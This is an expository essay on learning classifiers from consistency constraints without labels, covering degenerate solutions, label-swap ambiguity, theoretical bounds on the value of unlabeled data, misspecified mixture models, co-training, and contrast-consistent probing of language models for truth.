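# Learning from consistency without labels, from co-training to probing language models for truth

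## What does it mean to learn from consistency instead of labels?

A classifier is a rule that sorts examples into categories, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam" or images of handwritten digits into "2" and "3". Engineers usually build classifiers by supervised learning, in which people attach the correct answer, called a label, to each of many examples, and a program searches for a rule that reproduces those labels and also works on new examples. Learning from consistency is a group of methods for building classifiers with few labels or none. The program receives unlabeled examples and a requirement that certain answers agree or differ. It can check this requirement, called a consistency constraint, without having any of the correct answers.

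The usual reason to learn from consistency is that labels are hard to get. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, give the example of classifying protein shapes, where a single label takes expert crystallographers months of analysis. Most cases are less extreme, but unlabeled web pages and emails are still far easier to collect than labeled ones.

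### The vocabulary

Most of the theory deals with two categories, "positive" and "negative". The designer of a program that learns a classifier picks a hypothesis class, which is the set of candidate rules the program searches, such as all the ways of dividing a plane in two with a straight line. The target is the rule that gives the correct labels, and a candidate's error rate is the fraction of examples on which its label differs from the target's.

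Measuring an error rate requires labels, so a method without labels has to measure something else. In *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Balcan and Blum (2010) score how compatible each candidate rule is with each unlabeled example, from 0 to 1, and call one minus the average score the rule's "unlabeled error rate". For example, if the designer believes a gap separates the two categories, a rule loses points for each example close to its boundary. The program can then discard rules with a high unlabeled error rate without using any labels. How much this helps depends on whether the correct rule scores well and how many other rules score badly. If the examples are spread evenly through a ball, without gaps, every straight cut scores about the same, so assuming a gap eliminates nothing.

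Labels exist even when nobody has written them down. An email, for example, is either spam or not. Statisticians call such a quantity a hidden or latent variable, meaning one that affects the data but isn't recorded in it. A label-free method tries to infer the hidden variable from its effects on the data.

### Six points

Take six points on a line, at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12. The true labels, which the program never sees, are positive for the three on the left and negative for the three on the right. Six points with two possible labels each allow 2⁶ = 64 labelings. Now impose one constraint: any two points at most 2 apart must share a label. That ties the left three together and the right three together, so only two free choices remain, one per cluster, and four labelings survive:

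- left positive, right negative (the right answer);
- left negative, right positive (its exact reverse);
- all six positive;
- all six negative.

The constraint eliminates 60 of the 64 possibilities without using any labels. It is based on the assumption that points in the same cluster probably belong to the same class, which *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) calls the cluster assumption. Under this assumption, one class can still occupy several clusters.

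The count of four can also hold when there are many more points. In a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Balcan and Blum consider a large collection of points that falls into two equal groups, with every pair linked within a group and comparatively few links between the groups. Any labeling that separates few enough linked pairs must be close to one of the same four.

Requiring the program to label three points positive and three negative rules out the two constant labelings and leaves only the right answer and its reverse. Learning that the point at 1 is positive then rules out the reverse, so one label is enough to determine all six. Without this balance requirement, the same label would leave both the right answer and "all positive", and choosing between them would take a second label from the other cluster.

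### Degenerate solutions

The two constant labelings are degenerate solutions: they meet the constraint and carry no information about which example is which. They tend to be a worse nuisance in practice than the example suggests, because practical methods seldom use a hard rule like "at most 2 apart". Zhu and colleagues give every pair of points a weight that shrinks with distance and penalize a labeling f for each pair it separates:

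E(f) = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)², with wᵢⱼ = exp(−(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/σ²)

Here f is 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and σ sets how quickly the weights fade. With σ = 4, the correct labeling of the six points and its reverse each have a penalty of about 0.04, while any labeling that splits a cluster has a penalty of at least 1.7. The constant labelings separate no pairs, so their penalty is exactly 0, and a program that only minimized the penalty would always pick one of them.

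Zhu and colleagues avoid that outcome by fixing the values of f at a few labeled points. Even so, they found that the raw answers tended to be severely unbalanced on real data, where classes are often poorly separated. They therefore rescale the answers to match the expected class proportions. Xu, Neufeld and colleagues (2004) met the same problem in *Maximum Margin Clustering*, which looks for the labeling with the widest gap between two classes. The gap is unlimited if one class is empty, so they limit the difference in size between the classes.

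A balance requirement is a further assumption, though, and it can be false. Suppose the six points were six computer programs, all harmless. "All positive" would then be correct, but the balance requirement would force the method to label three of them malicious. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) raise this case in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Someone looking for malicious code will probably have mostly harmless examples, and without labels cannot tell how unbalanced the collection is.

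Logical rules can sometimes replace a requirement that labels be balanced. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) searches for labels that a language model can easily predict from one another. This criterion rewards giving everything the same label, so the paper adds simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be true. Read literally, that rule excludes labeling every answer true but still permits labeling every answer false, which the rest of the method has to prevent.

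### What unlimited data would settle

The reverse labeling is a different kind of problem because it is fully informative. It separates the six points perfectly into two groups but gives every point the wrong label. More points from the same two clusters would show their edges in finer detail, but not which cluster is positive.

The concept for this is identifiability. In *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables*, Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) describe it as the question of whether one could, in principle, recover the hidden quantities if one knew exactly how the observed data were distributed. If two different hidden set-ups would produce the same distribution of observations, we can't tell them apart with any amount of data. The six-point labeling is therefore not identifiable, strictly speaking, because the right answer and its reverse fit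 every observation equally well.

Constraints based only on agreement, disagreement and equal balance can't determine which group gets which label. If every label is swapped, two points that agreed still agree, two that differed still differ, and an even split is still even. This is the label-swap ambiguity. With r classes, there are r! ways to assign the names, which is 2 for two classes and 120 for five. Allman and colleagues consider identifiability up to such a renaming largely enough for practical use, and most theorems about learning without labels guarantee no more than that.

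The method of Xu and colleagues explicitly separates grouping the points from naming the groups. Before assigning labels, it solves for a table with an entry for each pair of points, 1 if the two belong together and −1 if they don't. Swapping the two labels throughout leaves the table unchanged.

Naming the clusters requires outside information, but only a little. One trustworthy label is enough. So is a weakly useful predictor, meaning a rule slightly better than chance. For example, a rule that is right on four of the six points agrees with the correct naming four times and with the reversed naming only twice. Unequal class sizes can also show which name belongs to which cluster, if the clusters differ in size and somebody knows which class is rarer.

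### Whether the grouping is the wanted one

The data and the constraint don't always determine a grouping. If the six points were at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and points at most 2 apart still had to share a label, each point would have the same label as the next, so all six would have the same label. If the labels also had to be balanced, no labeling would satisfy both requirements.

Even when the data determine a grouping, it may not be the one the user wants. Suppose the six points are statements by politicians, three from the left and three from the right, and their positions reflect vocabulary. The nearby-points rule then separates them cleanly by party. If the user wants to know which statements are true and labels the statement at 1 as true, the classifier will call every statement from the left true and every statement from the right false. If truth is unrelated to party, it will be right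 about half the time on a large collection of statements, even though it satisfies the rule perfectly.

It is easy to find data that can legitimately be grouped in two ways. Canavan and colleagues use LIAR, a collection of statements from a fact-checking website, which has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, with no correlation between them. Balcan and Blum object that much of the older theory assumes data contain a single natural distinction. For example, it assumes that positive examples come from one bell-shaped distribution and negative examples from another, so that with enough unlabeled data, only which group is positive remains unknown. But a set of documents may allow several distinctions that someone could plausibly care about.

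I think this is the more serious of the two questions, because the unlabeled data don't show when the answer is no. In their survey of the theory, *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, Mey and Loog (2020) note that methods relying on a false assumption can do worse than methods that ignore the unlabeled data, and that users usually cannot check the assumption. But without assumptions, unlabeled data help little or not at all in many settings.

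### Activations, probes and truth

The question of which grouping a method has found is especially pressing for language models, programs that learn to predict text. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a small classifier called a probe can read. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. This value serves as the probability that the sentence has some property, such as being true. If the sentences are already labeled true or false, fitting the weights is ordinary supervised learning. But those labels come from people. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model that learns to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and a model that learns to please human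 raters may produce errors the raters cannot spot. When people cannot check the answers, there are no reliable labels for training either the model or the probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues hope that a model represents truth internally anyway, since truth is useful for many tasks, and that a consistency constraint can locate it. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a probe that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

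The ambiguities of the six points also arise here. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything meets the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so Burns and colleagues also reward confident answers. Their training objective also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, they score both readings against the known answers and keep the better one, so the reported accuracy on a test set can never fall below 50%. This method of choosing a reading can't be used for questions whose answers nobody can check.

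### Other constraints

Requiring nearby points to share a label is one way to replace labels with consistency. The other main kinds of constraint work as follows.

- With two views of each example, such as the words on a web page and the words on links pointing to it, a method requires the label predicted from one view to match the label predicted from the other.
- In self-training, an idea from the 1960s, a model trains on its own guesses, called pseudo-labels, and many versions also require a guess to stay the same when the example changes slightly.
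- Where several noisy sources judge the same examples, a method uses the pattern of their agreements and disagreements to estimate how reliable each one is.
- Some methods assume that the hidden factors behind the data, such as the separate voices in a recording, vary independently, and search for a description in which they do.
- Given data from several environments, for instance different hospitals, a method keeps only those relationships between features and label that hold in all of them. This family does use labels, but it asks for consistency on top of them.
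- Contrastive learning takes pairs of related items, often two altered copies of one image, and looks for a representation that puts the members of a pair close together and unrelated items far apart.
- Payment schemes for reports reward people according to how their answers relate to other people's answers, with the aim of making honesty pay when nobody can check the truth.

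## When can unlabeled data improve a classifier?

Unlabeled examples show which inputs are common and which are rare, but a classifier has to predict the label for each input. Unlabeled data therefore help only if the distribution of inputs is related to how they are labeled. Most of the theory is about which relationships suffice and how many labels they save. Theorists usually compare a supervised learner, which sees only labeled examples, with a semi-supervised learner, which sees the same labeled examples and many unlabeled ones.

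### When the inputs and the rule are unrelated

Seeger (2002), in *Learning with labeled and unlabeled data*, a report that dates from 2000, works through the case with no connection at all. Suppose one set of numbers, μ, fixes how often each input occurs, and another set, θ, fixes the probability of each label given the input. A Bayesian learner starts with beliefs about both, P(θ) and P(μ), and multiplies them by the probability of the observed data. Let X and Y be the inputs and labels of the labeled examples, and U the unlabeled inputs. If θ and μ are independent to begin with, then

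P(θ, μ | X, Y, U) ∝ [P(Y | X, θ) P(θ)] × [P(X, U | μ) P(μ)]

The unlabeled inputs U appear only in the right-hand bracket, and θ appears only in the left. Summing over μ turns the right-hand bracket into a constant, which leaves P(θ | X, Y, U) = P(θ | X, Y). The learner could learn almost everything about μ from a billion unlabeled examples without changing its beliefs about θ.

To benefit from unlabeled data, the learner must start from a prior P(θ | μ), in which the likely labeling rules θ depend on the input distribution μ. It might assume, for example, that labels seldom change where inputs are dense. But Seeger warns in his chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning* that if such a prior is rigid and false, unlabeled data will concentrate the learner's beliefs on the wrong rules.

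Unlabeled data can be of some use even when they don't change our beliefs about the rule, as Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues point out in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (2019). An error rate weights each input by how often it occurs, so the input distribution can help in choosing among rules that fit the labels equally well. Suppose the rule is a cut-off on a line, the highest positive example is at 3 and the lowest negative one is at 7. Any cut-off between 3 and 7 fits the labels. If unlabeled data show that 20% of inputs lie in that range, a cut-off at 7 could be wrong on all of them, while one that splits those inputs in half can be wrong on at most 10% of all inputs. Mey and Loog trace this idea to a 2005 paper by Kääriäinen and put the best possible gain at a factor of 2.

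### The worst case

Is a factor of about 2 typical of what anyone can gain without assuming a connection? Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, conjectured that something like this holds in general. They gave the semi-supervised learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, which is better than any number of unlabeled examples. They then counted the labels each learner needs to come within ε of the best possible error rate with probability 1 − δ, when the labeling rule is the hardest one for it. The conjecture is that every hypothesis class H has a constant c(H) such that, for every input distribution,

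labels needed without knowing the distribution ≤ c(H) × labels needed knowing it

The constant may depend on the candidate rules but not on ε, so aiming for higher accuracy would never widen the gap. Ben-David and colleagues proved this for simple classes on the real line with smooth input distributions. Their proofs cover cut-offs when one of them is exactly right, and both cut-offs and unions of intervals when no rule has to be exactly right.

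The general conjecture turned out to be partly true. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, studied the case where some candidate rule is exactly right. They constructed a supervised learner and compared it, on every input distribution, with the best learner designed for that distribution. If the supervised learner may make twice the error, it needs at most order ln |H| times as many labels for a finite class of |H| rules. For infinite classes the factor is at most order d·ln(1/ε), where ε is the target error and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. This second factor grows slowly as ε shrinks, so the result falls a little short of the conjecture.

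The conjecture fails when the VC dimension is infinite. In a counterexample by Darnstädt and colleagues, inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and each candidate rule reads the label off one position in the string. Some positions are often 1 and the others are 1 more and more rarely, but the learner isn't told which are which. Unlabeled strings reveal the positions that are nearly always 0. The rules that read those positions are practically the same as "always answer 0", so the learner can drop them and choose among the few that remain, using on the order of 1/ε² + ln(1/δ)/ε labels. A supervised learner has to consider an unlimited number of positions, some of which will match any small set of labels by coincidence. However many labels it gets, it fails on some distribution in the family.

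The input distribution doesn't determine the rule here. Any position could still be correct, and the unlabeled data only show which positions we don't need to distinguish.

Göpfert and colleagues object that the comparison lets the semi-supervised learner have as many unlabeled examples as the distribution requires. They show that if the number of unlabeled examples u is a fixed function of the number of labeled examples ℓ, any problem that is learnable with unlabeled data is also learnable without it. If a semi-supervised learner succeeds with ℓ labeled and u unlabeled examples, a supervised learner with ℓ + u labeled examples can succeed by ignoring u of the labels and running the same method.

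Unlabeled data can still speed up learning on problems that labels alone would eventually solve. Göpfert and colleagues give an example with only two possible inputs, A and B, where each input's probability of being positive equals its share of the data. If A makes up 53% of the data, 53% of A's are positive and 47% of B's are. The best classifier therefore labels the more common input positive, and the learner can find that input by counting, without labels. If the two inputs are almost equally common, it will often pick the wrong one, but this adds almost no error. With ℓ labeled and u unlabeled examples, the expected excess error is at most about 1/√(ℓ + u), compared with 1/√ℓ from labels alone, so adding 10,000 unlabeled examples to 100 labeled ones reduces it from the order of 0.1 to 0.01. Göpfert and colleagues call the example artificial, and it works only because the input distribution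 determines which label is more likely for each input. They also prove that if the labels in even a small region may favor either class, by any amount, knowing the input distribution doesn't improve the rate.

### Mixtures: finding the groups, then naming them

Unlabeled data can help more naturally when each class produces its own cloud of inputs. The overall distribution is then P(x) = π·p₁(x) + (1 − π)·p₂(x), where p₁ and p₂ are the densities of the two clouds and π is the share of examples from the first. For some families of shapes, including bell curves, only one pair of clouds can produce a given mixture, apart from swapping their names. Enough unlabeled data therefore determine both clouds, and the best rule assigns each input to the cloud with the higher weighted density at that point. Labels are needed only to identify which cloud is positive. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture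 Models and Bayesian Networks* (Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, 2003) describes this as the procedure that Castelli and Cover analyzed in the 1990s.

Castelli and Cover proved that, with unlimited unlabeled data, the error rate approaches the lowest achievable rate exponentially fast as labels are added. For example, suppose the unlabeled data show how best to split the inputs into two classes, but not which class is which, and even the best rule is wrong on 15% of inputs. Each random label then supports the correct naming of the classes with probability 0.85. A majority vote picks the wrong naming 2.7% of the time with 5 labels and 0.27% of the time with 11.

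Matching clusters to classes is harder when there are several classes and very few labels. In a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell sorted messages from five easily confused computing newsgroups, using ten labeled messages and 3,000 unlabeled ones. A standard method, which alternates between guessing the labels and refitting the clusters, reached 58% accuracy. A slower search found mixtures that fitted the data better but reached only 51%, because it matched some clusters to the wrong newsgroups. With the correct matches, its accuracy would have been 67%. Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell note that anyone who knew a little about computers could have corrected the matches by looking at the ten most typical words in each cluster.

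### Which way the causes run

A mixture model generates the label first and then generates the features from it. Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that unlabeled data can help when the label causes the features, but not when the features cause the label. Mey and Loog illustrate the argument with medicine. Symptoms are effects of an illness, so if influenza and colds produce different patterns of fever and cough, undiagnosed records will contain traces of both patterns, which a learner can try to separate. But if the features are causes of the illness, such as smoking or exposure to asbestos, unlabeled data doesn't help, because a learner can't work out what smoking does to the lungs from records of how many people smoke.

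The argument assumes that the process turning causes into effects is independent of how common each cause is. When the features are the causes, the two independent pieces are P(x) and P(y | x), which is Seeger's case again. When the label is the cause, they are P(y) and P(x | y). The distribution of inputs, P(x) = Σ P(y)·P(x | y), and the rule the learner is after, P(y | x), then both depend on both pieces. To use this argument, one has to know which variables are causes and which are effects, and a real medical record usually contains both causes and symptoms. Mey and Loog mention a method by von Kügelgen and colleagues that uses the unlabeled data for the symptoms only.

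Even when the label produces the features, the learner needs to know something about how the inputs in each class are distributed. For example, two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 and 2, add up to a single hump that peaks at 1. A learner that knows each class follows a bell curve can still recover the two curves, but one that looks for a gap between the classes will go wrong, because the best cut-off is at 1, where the inputs are densest.

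### Clusters and gaps

The usual way to apply the cluster assumption is to place the boundary between classes in a gap, a region with few inputs. Ben-David and colleagues use the bell curves above to show that this can fail even when each class forms one clean cluster. In another of their examples, one bell curve is twice as wide as the other, and a cut where inputs are sparsest between them makes about a quarter more errors than the best cut. With less regular shapes, such a cut can make twice as many errors as the best one.

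A stricter version of the assumption, due to Rigollet, avoids this problem. It covers only the regions where the density of inputs exceeds some level, and says that each connected piece of those regions has a single best label. Ben-David and colleagues calculate that for k pieces in d dimensions, a semi-supervised learner needs on the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/ε² labels, and a supervised one at most (kd + ln(1/δ))/ε². Unlabeled data therefore reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor of d. They present this as a limit on the benefit, but d can be in the thousands for text or images, so the reduction could still be large.

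The gain from unlabeled data also depends on the width of the gaps between clusters. Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, found large classes of problems where semi-supervised learning does significantly better than supervised learning. In one of their settings, as Göpfert and colleagues summarize it, the improvement comes when the gap is wider than about u^(−1/d) but narrower than about ℓ^(−1/d), where u and ℓ are the numbers of unlabeled and labeled points and d is the number of dimensions. With 10,000 unlabeled and 100 labeled points spread over a unit square, this means gaps between roughly 0.01 and 0.1. The labeled points alone are enough to find a wider gap, and even the unlabeled points are too sparse to reveal a narrower one. For neural networks, theorists often replace clusters with expansion, a property of how examples of a class link to one another.

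### Counting the rules that remain

Balcan and Blum's notion of compatibility uses one formula to express different assumptions about how a good classifier fits the data, such as that its boundary lies in a gap between groups of points or that points in the same cluster share a label. Their "unlabeled error rate" measures how badly a classifier violates the chosen assumption. Co-training is one instance, in which the assumption is that predictions from two views of an example agree.

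To see how this saves labels, start with a finite set of |H| rules, one of which is correct. A rule with an error rate above ε agrees with m random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such rule agrees with all of them is therefore below |H|·e^(−εm), and to bring it down to δ takes

m = (1/ε)·[ln |H| + ln(1/δ)]

labels. Now use unlabeled data first, to discard every rule that visibly violates the belief. Let H(ε) be the set of rules whose unlabeled error rate is at most ε. If the correct rule has an unlabeled error rate of zero, then Balcan and Blum's bound is

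- (1/ε)·[ln |H| + ln(2/δ)] unlabeled examples, and
- (1/ε)·[ln |H(ε)| + ln(2/δ)] labeled ones.

The 2 appears because each of the two steps is allowed half of the total failure probability. With a million rules and ε = δ = 0.05, a supervised learner needs 337 labels. If only 100 rules are compatible, 351 unlabeled examples and 166 labels are enough. Eliminating 99.99% of the candidates only about halves the number of labels, because that number depends on the logarithm of the number of rules.

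The saving is much larger when the remaining rules are very different from each other. Suppose the data form two equal clusters and the same four labelings remain as with the six points. One label rules out the reverse of the correct labeling. Each constant labeling is wrong on half of all examples, so six random labels eliminate both with probability 97%. Balcan and Blum have a second bound for such cases, which counts groups of nearly identical rules instead of single rules.

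The benefit of unlabeled data depends on the correct rule being among those that remain after the incompatible ones are ruled out. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if no compatible rule is within ε of the correct one, the learner's error is at least ε, however many labels it receives. A supervised learner that kept all the rules would find the correct one given enough labels.

### When the model is wrong

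Cozman and Cohen studied this kind of damage for mixture models, in a chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*. A mixture model has parameters θ, which the learner chooses so as to make the observed data as probable as possible. If a fraction λ of the examples have labels, Cozman and Cohen show that with enough data the learner ends up with the θ that maximizes

λ·E[log p(x, y | θ)] + (1 − λ)·E[log p(x | θ)]

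where E is the average over the true distribution. The left-hand term rewards fitting inputs and labels together, and the right-hand term rewards fitting the inputs alone. If the model can represent the true distribution, the same θ maximizes both, and unlabeled data only make the estimate more precise. If it can't, the two terms generally favor different values of θ, and adding unlabeled examples moves the learner from one to the other.

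Their fictitious example is predicting a baby's sex from two facts about the mother: whether she craved chocolate and whether she gained less than 15 pounds. Half of the babies are boys. The craving is absent in 10% of mothers of boys and 80% of mothers of girls. Weight gain depends only on the craving: 70% of mothers without it gain less than 15 pounds, compared with 20% of mothers with it. The best rule predicts a girl if there is no craving and a boy otherwise, and it is wrong 15% of the time.

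The learner, however, wrongly assumes that craving and weight are unrelated once the baby's sex is known. Suppose it already has the correct craving rates and only needs to estimate how weight relates to sex. From labeled data, it correctly estimates that 60% of mothers of girls and 25% of mothers of boys gain less than 15 pounds. Its predictions then match the best rule despite the false assumption.

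With unlabeled data, the learner sees only that craving and weight go together. Its model allows one explanation for this, which is that both depend on the baby's sex. Let g and b be the estimated shares of mothers of girls and of boys who gain less than 15 pounds. To reproduce the unlabeled data, they must satisfy

- 0.40g + 0.05b = 0.315 (no craving, low weight gain), and
- 0.10g + 0.45b = 0.110 (craving, low weight gain).

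The solution is g = 0.78 and b = 0.07, which greatly exaggerates the link between weight and sex. The learner now predicts a girl for any mother who had a craving but gained little weight, and its error rate rises from 15% to 22%. Because its model fits the unlabeled data perfectly, only labeled examples could reveal the mistake, and a modest number would be enough.

Unlabeled data can improve a classifier even when its model is wrong. Cozman and Cohen also tried two Gaussian classes with two features. The learner ignored a correlation of 0.8 between the features in one class. The error rate was 7.36% with labeled data and approached 8.14% as the amount of unlabeled data grew without limit. When they changed the correlation to −0.8, unlabeled data improved the classifier.

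The effect of unlabeled data also depends on the number of labels. On Adult, a public data set of census records, unlabeled data helped a simple classifier that had 30 labels but hurt once the labeled set was larger. With 30 labels, the estimates have so much random error that almost any extra data reduce it, even if they pull the estimates toward a somewhat wrong answer. Cozman and colleagues suggest treating a rise in error when unlabeled data are added as a sign that the model is wrong, but this requires enough labels to measure the rise.

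### Avoiding harm

Mey and Loog report a proof by Krijthe and Loog (2018) that, for a broad group of methods that model only the boundary between classes, a semi-supervised learner cannot be guaranteed to do at least as well as the same learner without unlabeled data. Suppose performance is measured by counting errors, and the two learners give different answers on some of the unlabeled points. If nothing is known about the true labels, the supervised learner could be right on all of those points, and the semi-supervised learner would then make more errors.

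A weaker guarantee holds on average and in the limit of many labels. Mey and Loog describe a method by Sokolovska and colleagues (2008) that weights labeled examples much as pollsters weight responses, then fits the classifier to the weighted examples. If 60 of 100 labeled examples come from younger people and 40 from older ones, but unlabeled data show that the population is evenly split, the method gives each younger person a weight of 0.5/60 and each older person 0.5/40. As the number of labels grows, its estimates vary as little as those of any unbiased method, so in that limit it does at least as well as using the labels alone.

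The gain appears only when the model is wrong. A correct model has the same best parameters for every group of inputs, so it doesn't matter how common each group is. When the model is wrong, the best compromise between groups depends on which inputs occur most often, which can be learned from unlabeled data. The method doesn't need a connection between inputs and labels, but it does assume a finite number of possible inputs whose frequencies are known exactly, and it still learns the rule entirely from the labels.

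## When can two views of the same example teach each other?

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) introduced co-training, a method for examples that have two views, such as a web page's text and the words of the links pointing to it. Co-training trains one classifier on each view and uses the confident answers of each as training labels for the other. Suppose a program has to find the home pages of university teachers. From a few labeled pages, it may learn that links containing "my advisor" usually point to one. It can then label the other pages those links point to as teachers' pages, and learn which phrases are common in their text, such as "research interests". It can use those phrases to find more teachers' pages, and learn new link phrases from the links to those pages.

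Blum and Mitchell assume that each view alone is enough to determine the label. An example is a pair (x₁, x₂), and there are correct rules f₁ for the first view and f₂ for the second, with f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for every example that can occur. A pair of candidate rules is compatible with the data if the two never disagree on an example.

### Finding course pages with twelve labels

Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities. The task was to recognize the home pages of courses, which made up 22% of the total. In each trial they set aside 263 pages for testing and gave the program 12 labeled pages, 3 of them course pages. The other 776 pages had no labels. The program then repeated four steps 30 times:

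1. Train one classifier on the text of the labeled pages and another on the words in their links.
2. From a pool of 75 unlabeled pages, take the page that each classifier rates most likely to be a course page and the three it rates least likely.
3. Add these pages to the labeled set, with the labels that the classifier gave them.
4. Refill the pool with eight random unlabeled pages.

A third classifier multiplied the probabilities from the other two. The error rates, averaged over five random divisions of the pages, were as follows.

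| Error rate | Page text | Link words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labels only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| After co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Co-training halved the errors of the text classifier and the combined classifier, but improved the link classifier only slightly. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to express an accurate rule. If so, co-training worked well for the text classifier even though these pages violated the assumption that either view alone is enough to classify a page.

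This was one task on one collection of pages. The program also had help beyond the 12 labels, because Blum and Mitchell set it to add one new course page for every three other pages, to match the true proportions. Without that knowledge, a program could add too many examples of one class and drift toward giving every example the same label.

### Linking examples into a graph

A diagram shows why two views can reduce the number of labels needed. Each distinct page text is a dot on the left, each distinct set of link words is a dot on the right, and each page is a line joining its text to its link words. The dots at both ends of a line must have the same label, so all the dots connected by a chain of lines must share one too. These dots form a component, and labeling one page determines the label of every page in its component.

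If component j contains a share Pⱼ of all examples, the chance that m random labels leave the program unable to label a new example is

Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)^m

Suppose there are 1,000 possible texts and 1,000 possible sets of link words, all equally common. Half on each side are positive, and any text can occur with any set of link words that has the same label. A program that only memorizes the labels of texts needs about 3,500 random labels before it can recognize 97% of new pages. The graph has just two components, one positive and one negative, so a program that uses the graph needs only five labels to reach the same 97%. It also needs on the order of 7,000 unlabeled pages, out of 500,000 possible combinations of text and links, to connect both components internally.

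The saving disappears if the two views are always identical, a case that Blum and Mitchell call "unhelpful". Each dot on the left is then joined only to its copy on the right, so the graph has 1,000 components. Any rule gives the same label to both views, so the unlabeled pages can't rule any out.

Mislabeled or unusual pages cause the opposite problem. A single page with positive text and negative link words would join the two components, and the program would have to give everything the same label. Blum and Mitchell expect real data to contain such pages, so they suggest measuring compatibility as the share of examples on which two rules agree, although their proofs assume perfect agreement.

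### One sense per document

An earlier method can be understood in the same way. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky (1995) tried to determine which meaning an ambiguous word has each time it occurs, such as whether "plant" means a living thing or a factory. In 37,232 hand-labeled examples of ten such words, a word that occurred several times in one document had that document's main sense 99.8% of the time. Blum and Mitchell treat the document as one view of each occurrence and the neighboring words as the other.

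Yarowsky started with 7,538 occurrences of "plant" and two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing". The program labeled the 82 occurrences near "life" as living things and the 106 near "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% unlabeled. It learned other words that indicate each sense, such as "animal" and "equipment", from the labeled occurrences and used them to label more. It then used the one-sense rule to extend labels to other occurrences in the same document. One document mentioned "plant and animal life" in one place and plant cells in another, so the program could learn that "cell" also indicates the living sense. Repeating these steps produced more than 96% accuracy.

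The seed words act as a weakly useful predictor. They cover few cases, but they start the process and determine which group of occurrences has which meaning. Yarowsky's program could revise its labels, whereas the web-page program never removed a label it had added. In a document where several occurrences clearly meant living plants, Yarowsky's program relabeled one that it had taken for a factory. It also ignored the one-sense rule when the neighboring words gave strong evidence against it.

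### One view as a noisy label for the other

Memorizing labels works only if the same texts and links recur. Real pages are nearly all different, so a program has to generalize from the ones it has seen. Blum and Mitchell's main theorem covers this case and further assumes conditional independence given the label, which means that once we know whether a page is a course page, knowing its text doesn't help us predict its links.

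The theorem also requires a weakly useful predictor h, which uses only the first view. It must mark at least a share ε of all examples as positive, and the share of examples that are truly positive must be at least ε higher among those it marks than among all examples. Under these two conditions, co-training can learn both rules to any desired accuracy from unlabeled data alone, provided that the second rule belongs to a class that can be learned from examples with random label errors.

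The proof treats the answers of h as labels for the second view. For example, suppose half of 1,000 pages are course pages, and h marks the 200 pages whose text contains the word "handouts". Of these, 160 are course pages and 40 are not. As labels, the marks are often wrong:

- h misses 340 of the 500 course pages, an error rate of 0.68.
- h wrongly marks 40 of the 500 other pages, an error rate of 0.08.

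The theorem needs the sum of these rates to be below 1, and here it is 0.76. In general, if p is the share of positives, c the share of examples that h marks, and q the share of positives among those, the sum is

1 − c(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

Since c and q − p are both at least ε, and p(1 − p) is at most ¼, the sum is at most 1 − 4ε².

Labels from h are useful even though they are wrong for 68% of course pages, because the two error rates sum to less than 1. This means that h marks course pages more often than other pages, in this case 32% of the time compared with 8%. The program can make the two error rates equal by randomly changing 37.5% of the "not marked" labels to "marked". The label is then wrong for 0.68 × 0.625 = 42.5% of course pages and 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.375 = 42.5% of other pages. Since labels are now right 57.5% of the time for both classes, a learner with enough pages can average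 out the errors. The program doesn't need to know the right percentage in advance, because it can try every possible number of changes and compare the resulting classifiers on pages it has held back.

Conditional independence makes h's errors unrelated to the link words within each class. Among 200 pages whose links contain the same words, h will mark about 64 if they are course pages and about 16 if they aren't, so the program can tell which class the words indicate. But suppose the person who writes a page also writes the links to it, and uses "handouts" in the links whenever it appears on the page. The marks then match that word in the links perfectly, so the second classifier learns to look for it and copies h, including all its mistakes. More unlabeled pages only make the copy more exact.

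### Only four rules remain

Independence given the label is a strong assumption, as Blum and Mitchell point out in a footnote. It seems plausible at first for web pages, because different people usually write a page and the links to it. But it implies that any course text can occur with any course links, and any non-course text with any non-course links. The graph therefore has exactly two components, and only four pairs of rules are compatible with it: the correct pair, its reverse, "all positive" and "all negative". These are the same four possibilities that remained for the six points on a line.

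Unlimited unlabeled data would thus narrow even an enormous set of candidate rules to four. The weakly useful predictor only has to slightly favor the right one. Blum and Mitchell conclude that the assumption is "not really so plausible after all", since few real datasets are that tidy.

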